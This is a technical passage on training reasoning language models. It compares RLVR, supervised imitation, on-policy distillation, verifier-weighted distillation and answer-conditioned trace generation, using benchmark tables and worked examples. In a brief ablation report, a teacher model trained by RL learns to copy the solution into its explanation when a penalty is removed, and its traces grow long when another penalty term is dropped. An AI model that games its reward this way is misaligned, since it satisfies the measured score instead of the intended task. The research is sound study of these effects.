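Several later studies dispute the claim that RLVR can't extend a model's abilities beyond those it started with. Chen and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's 7- and 14-billion-parameter students and found gains across the range from pass@64 to pass@1,024, including on problems the students had not solved before. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) lists other replies. Some studies give credit only when both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and others run reinforcement learning for longer under careful control. The paper itself proposes ordering the training problems by difficulty, judged by how often the model solves them over many attempts.

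In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) make the most useful attempt to reconcile these results. Nobody knows exactly what data commercial base models were pretrained on, so they trained their own 100-million-parameter models on synthetic word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied GRPO with problems of various difficulties, and counted a test solution as correct only if both its steps and its answer were right.

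On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128, which matches Yue and colleagues' result. On longer problems, it improved pass@128 by up to 42 per cent, provided that the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve. The gains disappeared when the training problems were far too hard for the base model.

Yue and colleagues' mathematics and code tests probably fall mostly within what pretraining had covered, which would explain why they saw no extension. Chen and colleagues started from distilled students, which could sometimes solve hard problems that were otherwise out of reach. Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they gave their small model extra next-token training on problems near the edge of its ability before reinforcement learning. It did 10.8 per cent better on the hardest problems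 than reinforcement learning alone with the same total computing. Their models are tiny and their problems artificial, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to large models, but the mechanism is the same as in the five-step example.

### A proof in favour of verification

There is also a theoretical case against imitation. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, compare two ways of fine-tuning the same base model with n examples. A *verifier-free* method imitates n correct traces from an expert without using any scores. A *verifier-based* method samples n traces from the base model and receives a score for each, but does not use the expert's traces.

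Each model may write up to H tokens. A trace earns no reward until it reaches the solution and then 1 for every remaining token, so the reward depends on speed as well as correctness. If H is 1,000, a trace that reaches the solution at token 300 earns about 700, one that reaches it at token 900 earns about 100, and one that never reaches it earns 0.

The proof puts two conditions on the base model:

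- *Heterogeneity* means that its traces for the same problem differ widely in how quickly they reach the answer. The measure, σ, comes from adding up, token by token, how much the choice of the next token changes the reward an expert could still expect. At its largest, σ is proportional to H.
- *Anti-concentration* means that, on every problem, the base model has at least some fixed probability c of writing a trace that beats its own average reward by a margin of σ√κ. The number κ limits how much the expert may differ from the base model.

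A model whose traces score 700 half the time and 100 the other half would meet both conditions. Its average is 400 and σ is roughly 300, so with κ = 0.5 the threshold is about 612, which half of the traces exceed.

Under these conditions, Setlur and colleagues prove that imitation can fall short of the expert by an amount of order H/√n, while a simple verifier-based method falls short of the best permitted expert by at most order H/n. The imitation result is a worst case, meaning that every imitation method does that badly for some expert and some reward. The student can't tell from a limited number of traces which of several similar experts wrote them, and it has to copy slow solutions along with quick ones. With a verifier, the scores show directly which of the model's traces are better.

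If n grows in proportion to H, imitation's shortfall grows like √H and the other method's shortfall stays constant. With H and n both at 10,000, and ignoring constants, the shortfalls are 100 and 1, which are 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent of the highest possible reward of about 10,000. As a share of that maximum, imitation's shortfall is of order 1/√n whatever the length of the traces. The theorem's widening gap is measured in tokens, so it needn't mean a widening gap in the proportion of problems solved.

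Setlur and colleagues tested the theory in three settings. One was an artificial task in which GPT-2 XL, an older language model, had to produce a hidden sequence of five tokens somewhere in its output. Reinforcement learning with a learned verifier made better use of longer outputs and more data than SFT. When they made the base model's traces more uniform, SFT outperformed reinforcement learning.

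They next trained Llama models on MATH. The verifier-free students learned by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on traces that combined several wrong attempts with a right one. The comparison was best-of-N sampling, in which the base model writes N solutions and a trained verifier picks one. Best-of-N matched SFT with about an eighth of the test-time tokens or a sixth of the training data. SFT again did better on the problems with the most uniform traces.

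In the final comparison, best-of-N did better than s1, a model fine-tuned on traces from Google's Gemini, on MATH500 and AIME with the same amount of test-time compute. These two comparisons support using a verifier, but not reinforcement learning specifically, because best-of-N uses the verifier while answering and doesn't update the language model.

### How close the expert is, and who checked its work

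The theorem has limited bearing on R1 and its students because of what it assumes about the expert. Setlur and colleagues require the expert to stay close to the base model, as measured by the chi-squared divergence:

average over the base model's traces of (expert's probability ÷ base model's probability − 1)² ≤ κ

If the base model solves a problem with probability p and the expert always solves it, the divergence on that problem is at least 1/p − 1. Keeping this within κ = 0.5, a value that Setlur and colleagues use in an experiment, would require p to be at least two-thirds. If p is one in 1,000, the divergence is at least 999. The limit applies to the average over all problems, so the expert could be this far ahead on at most one problem in 2,000.

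An expert of this kind is a modestly improved version of the student. Setlur and colleagues restrict the expert in this way because a student may merely memorise the traces of an expert very unlike itself. Results from R1's students suggest that this danger is manageable, at least with hundreds of thousands of examples.

Verification also loses much of its advantage on problems the student rarely solves, which are the ones where a teacher is most useful. The full guarantee is of order H/(cn). If the base model solves some problem only once in 1,000 attempts, c can't exceed 0.001, and the guarantee is at least a thousand times weaker than when c is near 1.

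The term "verifier-free" is also misleading. Setlur and colleagues apply it to SFT on traces from models trained by reinforcement learning, because the student's own training uses no reward. This report's definitions class that as relocation. Their own experts also depended on answer checks. In the artificial task, they sampled the base model until it wrote a correct trace, and for MATH they had to know which attempts were wrong before joining them together. The theorem counts only the n traces the student receives, not the checks used to produce them. It is good evidence that scores are useful, but it provides little evidence about whether a student can benefit from scores that someone else collected.

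Kim and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on up to eight correct traces per MATH problem, generated either by the model itself or by its RLVR-trained version.

| Training | Accuracy on training problems | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% | 62.6% |
| SFT on the base model's correct traces | 74.7% | 63.4% |
| RLVR | 80.9% | 74.8% |
| SFT on the RLVR version's correct traces | 80.5% | 74.2% |

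The second row is close to the theorem's setting, since the expert is the base model with its wrong answers removed. As expected from the theory, imitation did much worse than reinforcement learning there. But in the last row, imitation recovered almost the whole gain, even though no verifier scored the student's own attempts.

The difference must come from the traces rather than the problems, because each model had solved about 97 per cent of the training problems at least once in 256 attempts. Real training evidently favoured correct traces that were better teaching material, whereas under the idealized formula for reinforcement learning the two files would have had the same mix of traces. Kim and colleagues couldn't identify what made the favoured traces better. The RLVR version's traces were about as long as the base model's and used fewer words such as "wait". The result also qualifies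 Yue and colleagues' conclusion, because even if RLVR only selects among solutions the base model could have written, a student can learn far more from the selected ones.

### Whether a second round of answer checks still helps

The table gives AIME 2024 scores for DeepSeek's models and averages over several benchmarks for the other two. The student in the last row finished 0.6 points behind its teacher after SFT alone, and Dev3 finished 4.1 points ahead of its teacher, Dev2, on AIME. Both students were the same size as their teachers and shared a base model with them. A smaller student is usually further behind its teacher after SFT, and reinforcement learning on its own attempts can then add a lot.

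| Model after SFT | Before reinforcement learning | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 7-billion student | 55.5 | 69.0 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek's 14-billion student | 69.7 | 78.6 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.3 | 51.7 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5 | 35.1 | 2.6 |
| Dev3 (671 billion) | 78.1 | 79.8 | 1.7 |

Chen and colleagues produced the first two results by RLVR on about 49,000 mathematics problems. The 14-billion-parameter student then scored above Dev2, its apparent teacher, and close to R1. The students gained 14.6 and 17.2 points on AIME 2025, which their original training could not have included.

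R1 still influenced this stage. Many of the collected problems had faulty questions or answers, so Chen and colleagues had R1 attempt each problem up to eight times and kept it only if R1's most common answer matched the answer key. This removed bad problems, but also any sound ones that R1 couldn't solve, so the student had little opportunity to learn from those.

More imitation might have produced much of the same gain. Another 14-billion-parameter model in the comparison, OpenMath-Nemotron-14B, reached 76.3 on AIME 2024 through SFT on mathematics alone, but it solved only 19.3 per cent of LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek's student, by contrast, improved from 53.1 to 58.9 on code after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone. Rewarding a model's own attempts seems to have harmed its other skills less than training it on a narrow set of text from another source.

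In a follow-up, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked whether better distillation makes later reinforcement learning unnecessary. They built seven datasets of R1's traces, ranging from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Adding new problems helped more than adding more solutions to existing ones. They then ran reinforcement learning on several of the resulting students. The students that were better beforehand were still better afterwards, but the gap was much smaller, so reinforcement learning can partly make up for having fewer traces. They report that it improved pass@k at large k even for strong students, mainly through gains on hard problems.

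How much a student can gain from reinforcement learning depends on the variety of its outputs as well as its accuracy after SFT. Reinforcement learning needs attempts that differ, and a student that writes nearly the same trace every time produces few groups with mixed scores. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the source of the Qwen3-4B and Llama figures in the table, changes SFT to keep the student's outputs more varied. In one comparison, reinforcement learning reached 58.7 per cent after this modified SFT and 53.7 per cent after ordinary SFT. Liu and colleagues address the same problem during reinforcement learning by adjusting how randomly the student samples.

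The form of distillation also affects the results of later reinforcement learning. *RL Starts before RL* (2026) compares reinforcement learning from a base model, from a model after SFT, and from a model after on-policy distillation, in which the teacher corrects text that the student has written. Starting from the distilled model led to the highest final score on all eight text benchmarks. In a separate set of 20 tasks involving images, the distilled model's scores rose during reinforcement learning on 19, so it could still improve through training with answer checks.

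*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) reports less encouraging results with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher trained with GRPO. On-policy distillation made rapid early progress and then stalled, and combining it with reinforcement learning gave no clear further gain. A third method, which uses the teacher's preferences to set how strongly the reward counts for each part of an attempt, kept improving. The answer checks therefore still provided useful information that the simpler combination did not use, even if the teacher had already learned most of what it could from them and passed it on to the students.

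Some of the disagreement may come from bugs in training code. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one study in which SFT followed by reinforcement learning did worse than reinforcement learning alone, and another in which SFT helped weak base models and harmed strong ones. It also describes a third, which found that some newer methods had appeared to beat SFT followed by reinforcement learning because of bugs in the training code. Once the researchers fixed the bugs, SFT followed by reinforcement learning gave the best results.

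## Teacher feedback on the student's own attempts, with and without answer checks

A student fine-tuned on a fixed set of traces gets no correction for its own mistakes, such as starting the list of primes with 3 in attempt 2. Reinforcement learning trains the student on its own attempts, but gives each attempt only one score.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the attempts and the teacher's token probabilities are used to correct them. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 report from Thinking Machines Lab, compares this to learning chess by playing one's own games while a coach grades every move. A beginner who watches a grandmaster instead sees positions they will rarely reach, and one who plays without a coach finds out only who won.

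### One update, token by token

The method needs only small changes to a program written for reinforcement learning:

1. The student samples an attempt at a problem.
2. The teacher model processes the attempt and computes the probability it would have given each token at that point. It generates no text, so a single pass is enough.
3. For each token, the software subtracts the log of the student's probability from the log of the teacher's.
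4. The update makes tokens with a positive difference more likely and tokens with a negative difference less likely. The student then samples new attempts.

At one position in the text, write π(a) for the student's probability of the next token a, and μ(a) for the teacher's. The loss is the KL divergence of the student from the teacher:

D = Σ π(a) log(π(a) ÷ μ(a))

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Training moves the weights in the direction that lowers D fastest:

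−∇D = Σ π(a) × [log μ(a) − log π(a)] × ∇log π(a)

Differentiating also produces the term Σ ∇π(a), which is zero because probabilities always add up to 1. The result has the same form as the gradient of the expected reward, with the bracket in place of the verifier's 1 or 0. The log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the student's therefore acts as a reward for writing that token.

Here are two tokens from attempt 2, with invented probabilities:

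| Token | Student | Teacher | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3" as the first prime | 0.40 | 0.02 | −3.00 |
| "75" as the final answer | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |

The update strongly discourages starting the list with 3. If the student's only other choice there is 2, and the student gives 2 a probability of 0.60 while the teacher gives it 0.98, then writing 2 earns +0.49. The student's average reward at that position is then −0.90, so D is 0.90.

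The update also slightly encourages the wrong answer, because once the list lacks 2, its numbers do add up to 75 and the teacher would continue the same way. Thinking Machines Lab shows a real example in which the student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher's probabilities penalized the tokens that began the mistaken reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it.

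So the teacher's feedback can locate an error, which a verifier's single score can't do, but it doesn't show whether the attempt is correct. The token rewards for a whole attempt y add up to log(μ(y) ÷ π(y)), which is positive whenever the teacher is more likely than the student to write y. If the teacher tended to count 1 as a prime and gave that token a probability of 0.7 where the student gave it 0.5, the student would earn +0.34 for the mistake in attempt 3 and would learn to make it more often.

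Changing one token also changes what the student writes later, but the formula leaves out this effect. Thinking Machines Lab found no benefit from including it. Leaving it out also allows training on unfinished attempts, which take less compute to generate.

SFT pushes the student to cover everything in the teacher's traces. Here the divergence is reversed, so the student can settle on one of the teacher's ways of solving a problem and ignore the others. But it gets feedback only on text it writes, so it may never learn a method it doesn't already try. Developers therefore usually fine-tune it on teacher traces first.

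### Qwen3's small models

Alibaba used both phases to train the six smaller Qwen3 models, which range from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), each student first imitated the teachers' written outputs. It then wrote its own responses, and training aligned its token probabilities with those of a teacher with 32 or 235 billion parameters. Alibaba later reused the procedure for small models that process images (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

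To compare this with reinforcement learning, Alibaba took one 8-billion-parameter student after the first phase and continued its training in two ways, using only mathematics and code problems:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on teacher outputs | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | not reported |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
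| SFT, then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation produced a better student than reinforcement learning did, with a tenth of the compute. It also raised pass@64 from 90.0 to 93.3 on AIME 2024 and from 83.3 to 86.7 on AIME 2025, while reinforcement learning left both unchanged. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* interprets this as a sign that the teacher broadened what the student could solve, but each increase amounts to one problem in 30.

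The 1,800 hours don't include the teachers' training, which relied heavily on answer checks. Alibaba paired every problem in its first fine-tuning set with a verified answer or tests, and removed traces that ended in the wrong answer. It then applied GRPO to 3,995 further problems with verifiers. After 170 steps, this raised the largest model's AIME 2024 score from 70.1 to 85.1.

### What Thinking Machines measured

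Thinking Machines Lab set out to reproduce Alibaba's result with public tools. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with traces from QwQ-32B, which brought the model to 60 per cent on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70 per cent. The lab extrapolated that SFT alone would need about 2 million prompts to reach that score. If this estimate is right, on-policy distillation used about a ninth of the computing SFT would need if the traces already existed, and about a thirtieth if the developer had to generate them.

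The lab used Qwen3-8B as the teacher because it worked slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter model, although the cost estimate assumes the larger one. Qwen3-8B was one of Alibaba's distilled students. The answer checks were therefore used to train a model at least two models before the new student, and they still contributed to the new student's training.

In another experiment, the lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics for 70 steps, using reinforcement learning with answer checks, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached the teacher's AIME score in fewer than ten steps, with 50 to 100 times less compute. When the lab trained the copy on 5,120 attempts at a single problem, it still roughly matched the teacher's score.

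The lab's explanation is that reinforcement learning spends most of its compute searching for good strategies, and a student that learns from the final teacher can skip that search. This is a very pure case of relocation, because the two models differ only in the training that used the verifier. It is also the easiest case for distillation, since the student could already write nearly everything the teacher could.

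A student can learn traits from its teacher that are unrelated to answer correctness. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes an experiment with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model in which the student learned to reason more briefly, as its teacher did, through on-policy distillation with no task reward. The student's performance stayed about the same.

### Several specialists, one student

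By 2026 developers were also using on-policy distillation to combine large models. R1's training had ended with a reinforcement learning stage that mixed reasoning problems with general requests. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pipeline in which DeepSeek replaced its mixed stage entirely with on-policy distillation. DeepSeek first trained a specialist for each field, using fine-tuning and then GRPO with prompts and rewards from that field. It then distilled all the specialists into one student.

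Other developers use the same arrangement with different numbers of teachers. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists trained with SFT and then verifiable rewards. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes five, and the *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes four for a student small enough to run on a phone. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two, one for reasoning and tool use and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. Usually the specialist in a problem's subject gives the feedback on it, so adding specialists doesn't increase the number of teacher passes.

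The reports give several reasons for not simply training one model on everything. In joint reinforcement learning, updates from different fields may compete, and the result of training on the fields one after another may depend on their order. Averaging the specialists' weights can improve one field at the expense of another. Fine-tuning on the specialists' traces would not correct the student's own errors. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, this problem is most visible in a model that has to work in every field at once.

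*Motif 3* (2026) gives the clearest account of where the answer checks are. Its developers started from one fine-tuned model and made seven specialists. They trained six with GRPO, using rewards from 13 groups of tasks:

- The mathematics specialist's rewards came from programs that compare answers, with a language model judging proofs and other answers that the programs couldn't handle.
- The code and science specialist's rewards came mainly from running its programs on test cases.
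- The tool-use specialist earned 1 for completing a task in a computer terminal and 0 for failing.
- The specialist for office documents had no ground truth to meet. A language model compared its documents with reference documents and rewarded it for winning.

The developers also ran the starting model on every candidate problem four to eight times beforehand and dropped the problems it never solved or solved too consistently. They trained the seventh specialist, for software engineering, by SFT on solutions that had passed their tests.

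In the final merging stage, the developers didn't grade the student's attempts, although they had used answer checks to train most of the specialist teachers. The student wrote one attempt per problem, the matching specialist supplied token probabilities, and the loss included no verifier's score. The results table in *Motif 3* covers only the finished model, so it doesn't show how much of each specialist's skill the student kept.

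*InfiX-V1* (2026) applies checks earlier, filtering its fine-tuning data with rules, program execution and model graders before training specialists with reinforcement learning. The merging stage can also preserve skills that no specialist teaches. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) cites Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which uses an earlier version of the student as the teacher for those skills.

Developers disagree about how much of the teacher's output to use. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that DeepSeek computes the divergence over the whole vocabulary because estimates from sampled tokens are noisy and can make training unstable. The *Motif 3* developers could have done the same but used only the probability of the token the student had written.

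### Letting the verifier adjust the teacher's influence

A developer with an answer key can add GRPO's loss to the distillation loss, so that training also takes into account whether the student's answers are correct. Shi, Ermon and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* that this hardly helps. They think this is because the verifier's few scores remain separate from the teacher's detailed feedback and don't correct it.

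Their method, published in November 2026, uses the scores to decide how far to follow the teacher on each problem. The student makes four attempts, and the verifier scores each one. The software also computes the log of the teacher's probability for each attempt divided by the probability under π₀, the student before training. Under the idealized formula for reinforcement learning, a log-ratio of this kind encodes a reward. The correlation between the two sets of numbers, c, measures whether the teacher prefers the attempts that turned out to be right. The loss at each position is:

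loss = D − λ × c × Σ π(a) log(μ(a) ÷ π₀(a))

With λ = 0, this is plain on-policy distillation. When c is positive, the extra term pushes the student past the teacher, further in the direction in which the teacher differs from the untrained student, and when c is negative, it pushes the student in the opposite direction. The student in effect imitates a target proportional to μ(a)^(1 + λc) · π₀(a)^(−λc).

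For the four attempts at the primes problem, the verifier's scores are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Suppose the teacher's log-ratios are 4, −2, 0 and −2, which strongly favor attempt 1 and count against attempt 4, which reached 77 with a wrong list. Then c is 0.41. With Shi and colleagues' usual λ of 0.25, the powers are about 1.10 and −0.10. If the verifier had rejected attempt 4 for its wrong list, c would be 0.94. The method therefore follows the teacher less closely here because the teacher penalized an error that the verifier did not detect.

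A correlation also can't be computed when all the scores are the same, and in about 65 per cent of the groups of four, every attempt passed or every attempt failed. For those groups, Shi and colleagues use a fixed push of 0.25, as if c were 1, so the verifier changes the size of the push on only about a third of the problems. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) had already proposed a fixed push on every problem, which needs no verifier, and Shi and colleagues include it in their comparison.

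### Blocking feedback that contradicts the verdict

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward*, start from a different failure. Plain distillation sometimes rewards tokens in wrong attempts, as with the answer 75, and sometimes penalizes tokens in correct ones. Their method, from August 2026, sets such rewards to zero. If r is the usual token reward, log μ(a) − log π(a), the new one is:

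- the larger of r and 0 when the attempt is correct
- the smaller of r and 0 when it is wrong

In attempt 2, which is wrong, the rule keeps the penalty of −3.00 for starting with 3 and removes the small reward for 75. Attempt 4 also starts its list with 3, but the verifier accepts that attempt, so the rule deletes the teacher's good correction. The rule also removes rewards for sound steps in wrong attempts. In the experiments, it zeroed the feedback on between 40 and 50 per cent of all tokens.

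Lin and colleagues tested whether the direction of the rule matters by reversing it, keeping only the feedback that contradicts the verifier. The student then averaged 44.6 over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 47.8 for plain distillation and 49.1 for the original rule. It had scored 42.0 before training, so even the feedback that contradicts the verifier helped.

Related methods apply the verifier's verdict to larger or smaller pieces of the data. Lin and colleagues describe RG-OPD (reward-gated on-policy distillation) as discarding an entire attempt when the teacher's signal conflicts with the verdict. Uni-OPD drops a problem if the teacher's scores don't separate right attempts from wrong ones by a safety margin. SG-OPD works on single tokens, strengthening feedback that matches the verdict and weakening feedback that doesn't. Lin and colleagues tested only SG-OPD, which averaged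 47.5 with their larger student, slightly below plain distillation, and 21.5 with the smaller one, slightly above plain distillation's 20.9.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures*, put the results of answer checks in the teacher's prompt instead of the loss. A verifier sorts the student's attempts, and the teacher gets two successes and one failure as context before it scores another attempt. Their main experiments use a copy of the student as the teacher and compare the method with GRPO and another form of self-teaching, so they don't show the gain over plain distillation from a separate teacher.

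### How much the verifier adds

The table gives percentages averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks for Shi and colleagues and over six for Lin and colleagues. The students have 4 billion or 1.7 billion parameters.

| Training | Shi, 4B | Shi, 1.7B | Lin, 4B | Lin, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 36.0 | 31.0 | 42.0 | 17.3 |
| Plain on-policy distillation | 64.7 | 50.9 | 47.8 | 20.9 |
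| Plain plus GRPO | 64.8 | 51.0 | 47.7 | 20.5 |
| Fixed push, no verifier | 65.3 | 52.3 | 47.9 | 21.6 |
| The study's own method | 66.4 | 53.3 | 49.1 | 22.8 |
| Teacher | 64.2 | 64.2 | 50.4 | 30.9 |

Both new methods beat plain distillation with both students, by 1.3 to 2.4 points, but only part of that gain comes from the verifier. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the fixed push accounts for about a third of the gain with the larger student and 60 per cent with the smaller one, so the answer checks add roughly one point. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the smaller student's score with plain distillation rises to 21.7 when the training uses the student's 64 most probable tokens instead of only the sampled one. This cuts their method's advantage with that student from 1.9 points to 1.1.

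Plain distillation provides 65 to 95 per cent of the improvement from the untrained student to the best one. The teacher's probabilities can therefore replace most of the signal that a verifier would give during the student's training. The remaining gain is consistent with the one clear gap in those probabilities, which is that they don't show whether a particular attempt is right.

However, every teacher in the table had already learned from answer checks through reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues even trained their smaller student on the same set of problems as its teacher. The last point or two therefore measures what answer checks add when used a second time, which is bound to be less than their total contribution.

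In several comparisons, plain distillation does as well as the alternatives or better. Shi and colleagues' larger student slightly outscored its teacher without any answer checks in its own training, so the teacher's level isn't a strict upper limit. On MATH500, Lin and colleagues' larger student scored 85.5 with plain distillation and 84.7 with their method. In a separate run on problems from a different dataset than the teacher's, plain distillation averaged 48.4, GRPO alone averaged 44.8, and a version of their method that compares each attempt with its group's average reached 49.4. These differences are small and come from small models on mathematics, and the tables give no margins of error.

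*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) used plain distillation to train a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles about who is lying, with an 8-billion-parameter teacher trained by GRPO. The student improved at first, collapsed midway through training, then recovered but remained below its teacher. With the paper's modified form of distillation, the same student surpassed the teacher's pass@1 of 64.5 per cent.

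## Giving the trace writer the correct answer

In most of the methods so far, developers use the answer key to score text that a model has already written. They can also put the key in the prompt, so that the model has the correct sum of the primes, 77, before it writes its first token. This makes a problem usable for training even if the model never solves it on its own, because explaining a known answer is easier than finding it. But the explanation may depend on having the answer already, in which case a student model can't use it to solve new problems.

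### STaR's hint for failed problems

Whenever STaR's model got a question wrong, Zelikman and colleagues added the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and asked for a new rationale, a step they call rationalization. If the new rationale ended in the correct answer, they removed the hint from the prompt and added the example to the training set, as though the model had reasoned unaided.

On CommonsenseQA, hints raised the share of training questions with a usable rationale from 69.7 to 86.7 per cent, and accuracy from 68.8 to 72.5 per cent. On GSM8K, hinted rationales covered only 0.5 per cent of the training problems. Accuracy rose from 10.1 to 10.7 per cent, but the run with hints also lasted ten rounds longer. Hints helped more with adding long numbers, where they let the model learn several lengths at once. Without them, it generally had to get good at one length before it made progress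 on the next.

Zelikman and colleagues also tried sampling more varied attempts instead of giving hints. This made the models worse, because more attempts reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a blind guess passes the filter one time in five. Some of the trained model's rationales were circular. The model wrote that the answer must have a certain property, asserted that one option had it, and chose that option.

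### Rewarding a teacher for useful explanations

STaR's model got no training signal for how well it explained a given answer. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, train a teacher specifically for this. The teacher receives a question with its full solution and writes an explanation that connects them. The software then runs a separate student model over the explanation and computes a reward from the student's token probabilities:

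reward = S − λ × K

- S is the average log-probability that the student gives to the solution's tokens after the question and the explanation, plus α times the lowest of those log-probabilities.
- K is the KL divergence of the teacher from the student, averaged over the explanation's tokens, plus α times the largest single value. Here the teacher has the solution in its prompt and the student doesn't.

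Cetin and colleagues set λ to 3 and α to 0.01. Nearly every explanation gets a different reward, so training can make progress before a first success, unlike with a verifier that gives only 1 or 0.

S alone would reward an explanation that just states the answer, since the student could then predict the answer easily. K penalizes such explanations. Suppose the teacher is almost certain to start with 77, and a student that hasn't seen the answer gives that token a probability of 0.001. The divergence at that token is log 1,000, or 6.9. This adds 0.07 to the average in a 100-token explanation but only 0.0007 in a 10,000-token one, so a teacher could dilute the penalty by writing more. The α term adds 0.07 at any length.

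Both precautions mattered. When Cetin and colleagues set α to zero, the teacher's traces grew to almost twice the length of R1's. When they removed K, the teacher learned to copy the solution into its explanation. A student trained on these explanations averaged 34.1 per cent across three benchmarks, down from 39.2 before training.

The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, trained for 125 steps on fewer than 17,000 mathematics and coding problems. Cetin and colleagues fine-tuned students of 7 and 32 billion parameters on its explanations of the same problems. They compared them with students trained on traces from R1, which the company Bespoke Labs had tidied with another model. The scores are averages over AIME 2024, MATH500 and GPQA Diamond:

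| Student | Number of traces | Untrained | R1's traces | 7B teacher's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1,000 | 39.2 | 42.4 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 17,000 | 39.2 | 46.6 | 49.5 |
| 32 billion | 1,000 | 53.2 | 65.6 | 71.4 |
| 32 billion | 17,000 | 53.2 | 71.5 | 73.2 |

The small teacher's traces did better in all four comparisons, including those where the student was over four times the teacher's size. With 17,000 traces, the margins are small. Each student answered each question only once, and the AIME difference is one problem at both student sizes. The advantage with 1,000 traces is more convincing.

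Before the reinforcement learning, Cetin and colleagues fine-tuned the small teacher on R1 traces rearranged into the new format. The student that supplied the reward was also distilled from R1, by Bespoke Labs. Even before reinforcement learning, the teacher's highest-reward explanations gave a student 90 per cent of the gain from R1's traces. The method therefore shows that a small model can turn solutions into good training text once it has learned R1's style, but not that it could have developed that style itself.

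### Training a model to reason back from the answer

Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, starts from a question in probability: given that a model reached the correct answer, which trace did it probably write? In the notation used earlier, with p for the pass rate, the answer is:

probability of y, given a correct answer = π(y) × R(y) ÷ p

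Rejection sampling leaves these same shares, so in principle knowing the answer needn't change the training file. It would only remove the need to sample until an attempt succeeds, which takes a lot of work if the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts.

No one can sample from this distribution directly on hard problems, so Korman trains an *inverse model* to approximate it. The student is Qwen3-0.6B after GRPO has stopped improving it. The inverse model is a copy of the student, fine-tuned to reproduce the student's correct traces when given both the problem and the answer. Fine-tuning alone failed because the inverse model tended to ignore the answer, which is only a few tokens long. Korman therefore adds a loss term that pushes the average log-probability of correct traces above that of incorrect ones by a set margin.

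For each new problem with a known answer, the inverse model writes one trace. The student then reads the problem and the trace and completes the answer. Korman keeps only the traces for which the student's answer is correct, and mixes them with correct traces that the student wrote unaided.

Korman tested this on 40,000 new Countdown problems. The table covers the hard test problems, which the original student solved in at most a quarter of its attempts. All figures are percentages.

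| Further training | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 38 | 64 |
| SFT on the student's own correct traces | 13 | 50 | 75 |
| SFT on a mixture, three-quarters from the inverse model | 19 | 64 | 87 |
| More GRPO | 23 | 59 | 79 |

The student failed all 32 attempts on 17 per cent of the new problems, so those problems provided no training signal for rejection sampling or GRPO. For 30 per cent of those problems, the inverse model wrote a trace that passed the filter.

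Korman points out that a trace could pass the filter merely by repeating the answer. One printed example suggests the inverse model did something more useful. The task was to make 244 from 75, 7, 7 and 4, and the student had failed 32 times. The inverse model, shown the answer 4 × ((75 − 7) − 7), divided 244 by 4 to get 61 and then built 61 from the remaining numbers. After training, the student solved the problem the same way. The student can use this method on other problems because dividing the target requires only information in the question.

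A Countdown answer is a whole expression, which reveals much of the solution. On GSM8K, where the answer is a single number, the method barely beat rejection sampling. Training only on inverse traces raised pass@1 on hard problems from 7 to 15 per cent, while training on the student's own correct traces raised it to 13 per cent. However, training only on inverse traces also lowered pass@1 over all problems from 82 to 76 per cent.

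### Correct traces that make a student worse

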